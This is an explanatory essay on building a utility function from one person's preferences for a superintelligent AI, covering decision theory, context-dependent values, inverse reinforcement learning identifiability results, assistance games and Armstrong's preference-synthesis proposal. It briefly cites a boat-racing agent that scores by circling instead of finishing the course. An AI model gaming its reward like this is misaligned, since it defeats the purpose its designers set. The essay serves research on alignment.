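# Using one person's preferences as the objective for a superintelligent AI, and how human values depend on context

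## What it means to give an AI one person's preferences

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act in accordance with the values of one or more people. Researchers often represent those values as preferences, a concept from economics and decision theory. In the simplest version, designers work out what a single person wants, express it as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, and build an AI that acts to make that number as high as possible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this "preference matching" in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise this view, but note that several of the main methods for training AI on human behaviour and judgements assume that such a function describes people well.

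The proposal is more demanding when the AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, because it would apply one person's utility function in situations no one has faced. People choose differently as their circumstances change. Whether this is a problem for the proposal depends on what "preference" and "utility" mean, and on what changed between one choice and the next.

### Preferences and utility functions

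A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome over another. Observers infer revealed preferences from what a person does, while stated preferences are those the person reports when asked. The two can differ, as when a smoker buys cigarettes every day but says they would rather not smoke.

Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), regard it as a judgement that explains the choice. When a person cannot decide but has to pick, they will still pick something, so a ranking always exists under the economists' definition but may not under the philosophers'. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one with material security and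 no political freedom. This person may judge neither option better and still deny that they are equally good.

A utility function is a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Machine learning researchers usually work with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action along the way. If only the order of the outcomes matters, any numbers in the right order will do, but comparing gambles also depends on the gaps between the numbers. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

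John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when the numbers can carry more information than this. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield different prizes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
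- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prize.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

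The encyclopedia illustrates this with holidays. A person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the person is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The utility function now covers choices the person has never made. An 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has a utility of 0.8, so it ranks above Bangkok, and a 70% chance ranks below it. But these new choices are all gambles over the same three cities, and the theorem doesn't provide a utility for any other city, such as Dublin.

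The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money through their own choices. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. They end up with A again, but with less money.

### Why designers want a function

An AI could instead copy the person by learning their policy, the rule that determines what they do in each situation. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who consider the reward function a better thing to learn because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's goal is still useful to know in a different car or on a different road, where their exact movements of the wheel are of little use.

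Value learning means having an AI infer what humans value instead of having people write the objective by hand. "Ambitious" value learning aims for a utility function so complete that an AI optimising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. One family of methods for this, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a reward function is preferable when the AI has to do better than people. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, makes the same point by noting that imitation can at best match human performance.

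Mistakes in the objective are more harmful when an AI is meant to outperform people. An optimiser picks whichever available option scores highest. If it is weak and searches only a few familiar options, a small mistake in the scores seldom does much harm. But a stronger optimiser can reach options far outside anything the person has considered, and if the function wrongly rates one of them very highly, the optimiser is likely to choose it. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it could score well by crashing round in circles. They expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems surpass human performance, act too fast for constant oversight and take on more complex tasks.

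Yudkowsky points out in *Fake Utility Functions* that a utility function can contain any number of terms, so complexity by itself is no obstacle. He worries about leaving one out. A superintelligence whose utility function included everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives could produce something worse than death. This warning is an early statement of value fragility, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under intense optimisation.

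Shah describes ambitious value learning without recommending it, and in the comments calls it difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. To examine the idea, the post assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories, and watch what they do. A reader objected that a person with different life experiences would be a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and counting all their memories so far as part of them, but conceded that anyone who fully accepts the objection has good reason to reject every scheme in which an AI optimises expected utility. The objection concerns context, specifically how much of a person's situation can change before the function no longer describes that person.

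### Three kinds of context-dependence

Context here means everything about a choice other than the outcomes on offer. It includes the wording, the other options, the time, and the person's mood and role. People call a preference context-dependent in at least three cases, and how well a utility function can represent the preference varies greatly between them.

Sometimes the outcome itself differs. A person who orders soup on a cold day and salad on a hot one has not changed their mind, because soup is warming only on the cold day. Decision theorists have long allowed for this. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the description of an outcome therefore has to include everything that matters to its value. For example, "I drink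 lemonade this weekend" is too coarse if the weather matters, so the description should be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather." If it also matters who else is drinking, the description has to include that too.

In other cases, a person ranks identical outcomes differently because of the wording or the other options. A patient agrees to an operation when told that 90 out of 100 patients survive it, and refuses when told that 10 out of 100 die. Psychologists study such reversals in framing experiments. The other options can have a similar effect. A buyer might compare cars by whichever feature stands out in each pair, such as speed for A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C. That buyer can easily end up preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. No three numbers can be ordered that way, so no utility function over the three cars fits. Philosophers disagree about whether the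 buyer has made a mistake. Larry Temkin, among others, sees no reason why such preferences should be transitive, while John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

A person may also apply different standards in different roles. For example, a manager tells a colleague plainly that his business plan is weak, and would think less of herself for softening it. That evening her brother presents a plan with the same faults, and she backs him in front of the family. She puts candour first at work and loyalty first at home. Misleading wording doesn't explain the difference, and she would defend both choices on reflection. Her case differs from that of the diner choosing between soup and salad, even though wounding a brother is also a different outcome from wounding a colleague. The diner applies a single standard, comfort, and an observer who understands it can guess what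 the diner will order on a mild day. The manager has two standards. A single function covering her whole life would have to specify how to weigh them against each other, and she may never have decided that. If her brother takes a job in her department, we can't tell from her past conduct what she would want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences conflict across contexts. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: the person evaluates the options separately under each value, weighs the values against one another in a way that depends on context and may leave some options unranked, and then decides. They would align an AI that has a narrow job with standards specific to its task or role, instead of with the person's preferences.

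Behaviour alone often does not show why a person's choices change with context. Someone who has soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday may be responding to the weather, the order of the menu, or the presence of a client at Tuesday's lunch. An AI ordering for this person should take the weather into account, presumably ignore the menu order, and find out what is suitable for lunch with a client.

### Restoring consistency by redescribing the outcomes

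Writing the context into the description of the outcome can make any of these patterns fit a utility function. Filipović (2024) explains how in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, starting from an example of Broome's in which Maurice's preferences run in a circle. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

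The circle disappears if we treat "home" as two outcomes, home without cowardice and home with it. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third and home with cowardice last, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent his preferences.

The problem is that relabelling outcomes in this way can remove any circle of preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about each pairing. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become as consistent as Maurice's. Violations of independence can be removed in a similar way. If winning nothing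 feels worse to people when they have turned down a sure prize, we can list "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome.

If each option is labelled with its rival, as in Herb's case, no choice is evidence about any other. Without the labels, ten options make 45 possible pairs, and if a person ranks the options consistently, an observer who sees the nine choices between neighbours in the ranking can deduce the other 36. With the labels, there are 90 outcomes, and each occurs in exactly one choice. A function that gives a 1 to whatever the person took and a 0 to whatever they passed over will therefore fit any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar function for a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. It gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, so it fits them perfectly but is useless for predicting what the shopper will buy next time.

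Maurice's redescription is better than Herb's because cowardice can also matter in other choices. It suggests, for example, that he would also choose parachuting over staying at home, and his behavior could disprove that. One could therefore allow only redescriptions that simplify the overall account of a person's choices, although Mindermann and Armstrong prove that simplicity alone cannot identify a person's reward function. Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which requires a prior view about which preferences are rational. Filipović argues that the rule gives no clear answer in similar cases, for example if Maurice would merely feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. He concludes that the known restrictions are either too permissive or unjustified, and suggests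 giving up the assumption that requirements like transitivity hold in every domain. An AI designer cannot tell from the record of a person's choices which differences in context count, so somebody has to decide.

Contexts that the person has never encountered are harder still. Suppose the function takes both an outcome and a context, and the designers have observed a thousand contexts. Two functions can agree on all thousand and give opposite rankings in the next one, and the designers would have no basis in the data for choosing between them. In the discussion of his post, Shah answers the complaint that people have no true utility function by saying that one could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function that makes it optimal. That may well be right, but it shows only that a function exists, not how to obtain the ranking.

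Sotala (2016) gives a historical example in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land without limit, so when aircraft arrived, every transcontinental flight was potentially a long series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala's explanation is that the change did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. That judgement can't be derived from a bare preference for unlimited ownership "upwards", because the preference leaves out why anyone wanted such ownership.

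*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem and proposes that an AI infer some of a person's values from their other values, as well as from their behaviour. It argues that human values have a rational structure that makes such inferences possible, and that simple utility functions have obscured this structure. But the approach depends on correctly identifying the person's reasons. Two landowners in 1900 might have had the same preference about the air above their fields, one because he wanted quiet and the other because he believed property has no upper limit, and only the second would have objected to a high-altitude flight.

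## Formal results on inferring preferences from behaviour

The two landowners could have behaved identically until aircraft arrived, because neither had any occasion to act on his reasons. An AI that learns values by watching people has to infer a reward function from behaviour like theirs. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, since the late 1990s and have proved a good deal about what an observer can learn from behaviour.

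### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a car. The states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are control signals, and a driving simulator supplies the probabilities.

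A typical method then has four steps:

1. Record what the person did in each state.
2. Choose a behavioural model, which is a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act.
3. For each candidate reward function, calculate how probable the recorded actions would have been under that rule.
4. Combine the results with a prior, meaning the probability each candidate had before any data came in.

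The simplest behavioural model has the person always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Many researchers therefore use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum taken over all available actions a′.

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how reliably they choose the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one.

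Suppose a person chooses between cake and fruit every day, and cake is worth 1 more to them. With β = 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that they choose cake. An observer who assumes β = 1 and sees them choose cake on 73 days out of 100 would infer a gap in value of about 1. An observer who assumes β = 2 would infer a gap of about 0.5 from the same choices, because the choices determine only the product of β and the gap. If the person chooses cake on all 100 days, the data put no upper limit on the gap.

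The model treats mistakes as random, with serious ones less likely than minor ones, so it cannot account for a person who makes the same serious mistake every day.

### What rational behaviour leaves open

Even people who make no systematic mistakes do not reveal a unique reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much remains open for a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which leads to choices much like the Boltzmann-rational ones. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The person's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free. The observer can pick any "value function" v, which gives a number for how good it is to be in each state, and exactly one reward function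 will then fit the policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), with the sum taken over all next states s′.

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, λ is the size of the bonus for unpredictability, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability of each next state. Under this formula, an observer can explain the same behaviour by assigning reward to the action itself or to what it leads to. For example, a student who revises every evening may enjoy revising, or may dislike it and care about the exam.

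Cao and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. For example, we might learn something about the student by seeing what happens when the exam is cancelled. The proof assumes that the observer knows λ, the discount factors and the transition probabilities, and that the reward function is the same in both environments. The last assumption is doubtful for a person whose preferences depend on context. If someone is blunt at the office and gentle at home, the method treats both behaviours as evidence about a single reward function.

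*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead considers two experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. This is less useful for inferring one person's preferences, because we would need someone else who wants exactly the same things.

Designers can also settle the free numbers by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on methods that use an "anchor action", whose reward the designers fix in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related condition, in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. These conditions give a unique answer, but they are also assumptions about the person. For example, if the designers set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every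 state, they assume that doing nothing is worth as much to someone in pain as to someone who is well.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on where the AI will use the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the ambiguity is harmless for the standard behavioural models if the AI stays in the environment where it learned, but that nothing guarantees good behaviour once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Suppose a person often goes on outings when sun and rain are equally likely. An outing might be worth 4 in the sun and 0 in the rain, or 2 in either. Both average 2, so both explain the same choices, but only the second gives a reason to go when rain is certain. A superintelligent AI would constantly change such probabilities.

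### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward

All these results take the behavioural model as given. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. In their setting, the AI already knows the whole policy and the environment, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

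Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the person's actual policy. This planner is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone rules none of them out.

For a concrete case, take a woman who can have cake or fruit every day and always eats cake. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy whatsoever. For hers, they look like this:

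| Interpretation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an AI maximising her reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake-hater | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Creature of habit with no preference | Eats cake regardless of the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

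Nothing the woman does can refute the interpretation that she hates cake, though most of us would dismiss it. If she refuses cake after a visit to the dentist, the cake-lover's reward function assigns 1 to refusing it in that state and the cake-hater's assigns −1, so both interpretations account for the exception. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is another action. A cake-hater who reliably does what is worst for her would say she loves cake, since that gets her more of it.

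The AI could do a lot of harm by choosing the wrong interpretation. Regret is the difference between the most reward the AI could have obtained for the person and the reward it does obtain. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. In the cake example, if rewards can range from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from serving fruit to someone for whom cake is worth 1 and fruit −1. An AI that always serves the same food risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin can limit its expected regret to 1, and no strategy guarantees less. To estimate how likely the worst case is, the designers would need probabilities for the different reward functions, which they can't get from the behaviour.

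When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, but a preference for simple pairs does not rule out the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so a compatible pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. For the cake-lover, a program needs only the policy, an instruction to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a search for the highest number.

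Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a compatible pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. The correct account of the woman may be that she values her health above cake but gives in to whatever is in front of her, but an account in which she wants to be ill fits her behaviour equally well and is about equally simple.

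The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give evidence for this but no proof. They point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to contain the size of this effect for each product and each person. The result about opposite reward functions holds without this conjecture.

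People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that humans share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Designers would have to give an AI such assumptions, and Armstrong later proposed taking them from the mental models of the person whose preferences the AI is inferring.

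### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the same gap three years earlier, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano called this version "easy" because it removes limits on data and computing power, but he considered it wide open, and very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

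To do better than the person, the AI has to depart from their behaviour, and it needs to know where. Suppose a mayor has always put off repairing bridges. An AI running the city for her could treat the delays as mistakes and repair the bridges early, or it could conclude that she cares more about low taxes and keep delaying. Both interpretations fit her record. More accurate prediction would not show which is correct, because a perfect predictor would predict more delay in either case. Christiano therefore regards the model of the person's errors as the central part of the method, since it determines which parts of their behaviour the AI keeps.

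In narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple model of their errors works. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, and expects a full model of human error to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour. There may also be no right answer to the question of what the human brain is optimising. The most principled answer might be reproductive success, which isn't what Christiano hopes to find.

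### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, designers have to assume some behavioural model and accept that it is imperfect. Steinhardt and Evans give examples of how a model can predict behaviour fairly well and still get the person's values wrong. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the mind. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values.

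They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing the paper isn't worth the work to her. A second model, given the same choices, allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that she doesn't care.

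Long-term plans also make preferences hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes their goal could be right every time, but a few small errors would bring it below 99%, and a system trained only to predict would then favour the model that is wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that details of behaviour can reveal the goal (for example, how someone studies can show what they are studying for), but they warn that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the real mechanism. They add that a long-term plan only shows up in a long record of one person, while internet companies mostly hold short records of many people.

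Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's real one, however small the difference. A slightly wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes can have the same effect. These are worst-case results, so they don't tell us how large the error would be for a typical person. But researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person was using.

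### Modelling biases and learning them

The most direct reply is to put known biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days later, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

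In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Over three trips, the agent eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once. A standard model infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and this probability rises if we initially assume that random mistakes are less likely. Evans and colleagues then showed 120 people trips that suggested a preference for the café, and asked them to explain later trips similar to those in the example. The participants rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

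The experiment suggests that the model infers preferences much as people do, but it can't show that the model is correct, because the agent was fictional. The result also depends on the researchers' decision to treat the discounting as a bias, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. Someone who sees nothing wrong with wanting to enjoy a doughnut now could conclude from the same three trips that the agent prefers doughnuts.

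A person's bias can even help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that yes-or-no decisions reveal more about how a person trades off two kinds of mistake when the right answer is uncertain. A doctor who sees only obvious cases never has to show whether she would rather treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one. This result also covers people who decide imperfectly, but it assumes that the trade-off between mistakes is the only thing to learn.

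Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried using a neural network to learn the planner from data. The impossibility theorem means they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and either that the AI knows the person's reward function for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

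They tested both versions on twelve simulated agents moving around small grids, some optimal and others short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The score was the share of the maximum reward that the AI could obtain using the reward function it had inferred. On average, the version with some known rewards scored 89.5% and the version that assumed near-optimality scored about 86%. The same network scored 79.7% when trained to treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational and 67% when trained to treat every agent as optimal.

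Shah and colleagues were nevertheless cautious, because the neural network planned poorly. For an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But that comparison favours the exact planner, which already had the right model of an optimal agent. Over all twelve agents, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, worse than either learned planner.

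When the researchers removed the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal, the inferred reward functions scored only about 3% of the maximum. Yet on new grids, the same systems correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that kept the assumption. Christiano's argument would lead us to expect this, since a system can predict behaviour accurately even when the reward function it infers is wrong.

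### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone trying out film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. If we assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time, an observer can learn which option is best by looking at the latest choice. But no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others, which an AI needs to know when it has to choose between gambles.

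The observer can recover the gaps between rewards under the stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates converge on the true rewards. To do this, the observer counts how often the person chooses each option, and must also know β and the sum of all the rewards. Both results assume that the person is gradually discovering a fixed reward function. If watching thrillers gave the person their taste for thrillers, there was no such function to discover at the start.

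In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose a restaurant is good on 40% of visits, and a diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. The restaurant then seems good to this diner 70% of the time. An unbiased diner whose restaurant really is good 70% of the time will behave exactly the same way, if both diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which diner is biased, however long the observer watches.

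Intervening can help an AI detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad experiences more heavily the more they expected good ones. If the AI arranges a long enough run of bad meals, an unbiased diner stops going and a strongly biased one keeps returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of failures is enough when the diner's initial confidence is high. The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on expectations, and they leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. The method's obvious drawback is that the AI must deliberately give people bad outcomes. It also can only be used to distinguish between two models of the person that the designers wrote down beforehand.

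### Assistance games

An AI could learn what a person wants while working with them, rather than only by watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, which later authors call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as the human acts. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that its owner wants coffee, it should fetch coffee without wanting any itself.

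Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, made this idea the basis of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because the person has information about those preferences that the machine lacks.

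The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human thinking only of her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, those items are worth 1, but the robot learns that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

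The human's best behaviour in the game differs from their best behaviour when acting alone, and the robot has to know which it is seeing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the more general point that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. That formulation also assumes that both players know the initial distribution over θ.

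Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem therefore also applies to the assistance game. If two interpretations of a person give every action the same probability, observing more actions never changes the robot's relative confidence in them. A robot that starts out considering the cake-lover and the cake-hater equally probable will still do so after a lifetime of conversation. The designers have to rule out the cake-hater at the start, through the prior or the model of the human.

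When the goal is well defined, the approach can work at scale. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158, and more of each house got finished. It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player removed a single block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

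Laidlaw and colleagues could do this because they had a dataset of houses to use as the prior, a model of how people build, and a reward that counted correct and incorrect blocks. The player could also see the finished design from the start. The original definition of the game likewise requires θ to be fixed and known to the human. The manager with the brother has never decided how to weigh candour against loyalty, so she has no θ on that point to teach the robot.

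## A proposal to build one utility function from a person's mental models

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a procedure for building a single utility function, which he calls U_H, for one human at one moment. An AI would use the many small preferences it finds in that person's mind to settle questions the person has left open, such as the manager's choice between candour and loyalty. He explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) that the proposal grew out of the theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants.

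Armstrong names four ways in which human values differ from a utility function, and his research agenda has a response to each:

| Human values are... | Response |
|---|---|
| Changeable | Build the function for one moment, or a short period around it |
| Manipulable | Ask only short questions, and remove any incentive for the AI to influence the answers |
| Contradictory | Give each preference a weight and add them up |
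| Underdefined | Extend existing preferences to new situations, and trust answers about extreme situations less |

He considers underdefinedness the hard problem and the others relatively easy. His example is a race of people bred to be slaves, who want very strongly to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Our usual views about slavery assume that slaves are coerced and that people mostly enjoy what they want. Few of us have considered a case where both assumptions fail, so we have no preference about it for an AI to find.

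### Finding preferences in mental models

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which exists within a person's mental model of a small part of the world and compares situations that differ in only one respect. For example, someone going to the cinema may prefer to take a friend. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the preference.

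*Partial preferences and models* states this formally. We divide the description of a world into y, which the mental model is about, and z, which is everything else. A partial preference ranks the world with one value of y, y⁺, above the world with another, y⁻, for every z. Armstrong later replaced this definition because it cannot express a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better the world is", which compares more than two levels of smiling (*Toy model piece 1*).

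Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental judgements as preferences is itself a normative assumption. But the judgements give the AI evidence that behaviour can't. The woman who always eats cake would behave the same way if she were a perfectly anti-rational cake-hater, but her brain would presumably be different, because it would label cake as the worse option.

Suppose the manager's brother has now joined her department and is about to present a weak plan to the team. The AI finds two relevant partial preferences:

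- Candour: it is better for a person with a weak plan to hear what is wrong with it. Weight 2.
- Loyalty: it is better for her brother not to look foolish in front of others. Weight 3.

The weight measures how strongly she holds the preference. To use either one, the AI has to know what "weak plan" or "foolish" means in her mental models. This is called the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong would tackle it by testing how well an interpretation predicts behavior. If researchers believe that a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, but it predicts sex better than it predicts eating, their interpretation is wrong. The AI usually doesn't need an exact definition, because each concept has a "web of connotations", other things that normally come with it. When the manager's brother looks foolish, people laugh, he feels hurt and his colleagues think less of him. As long as these go together,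 the AI doesn't have to decide which of them she cares about.

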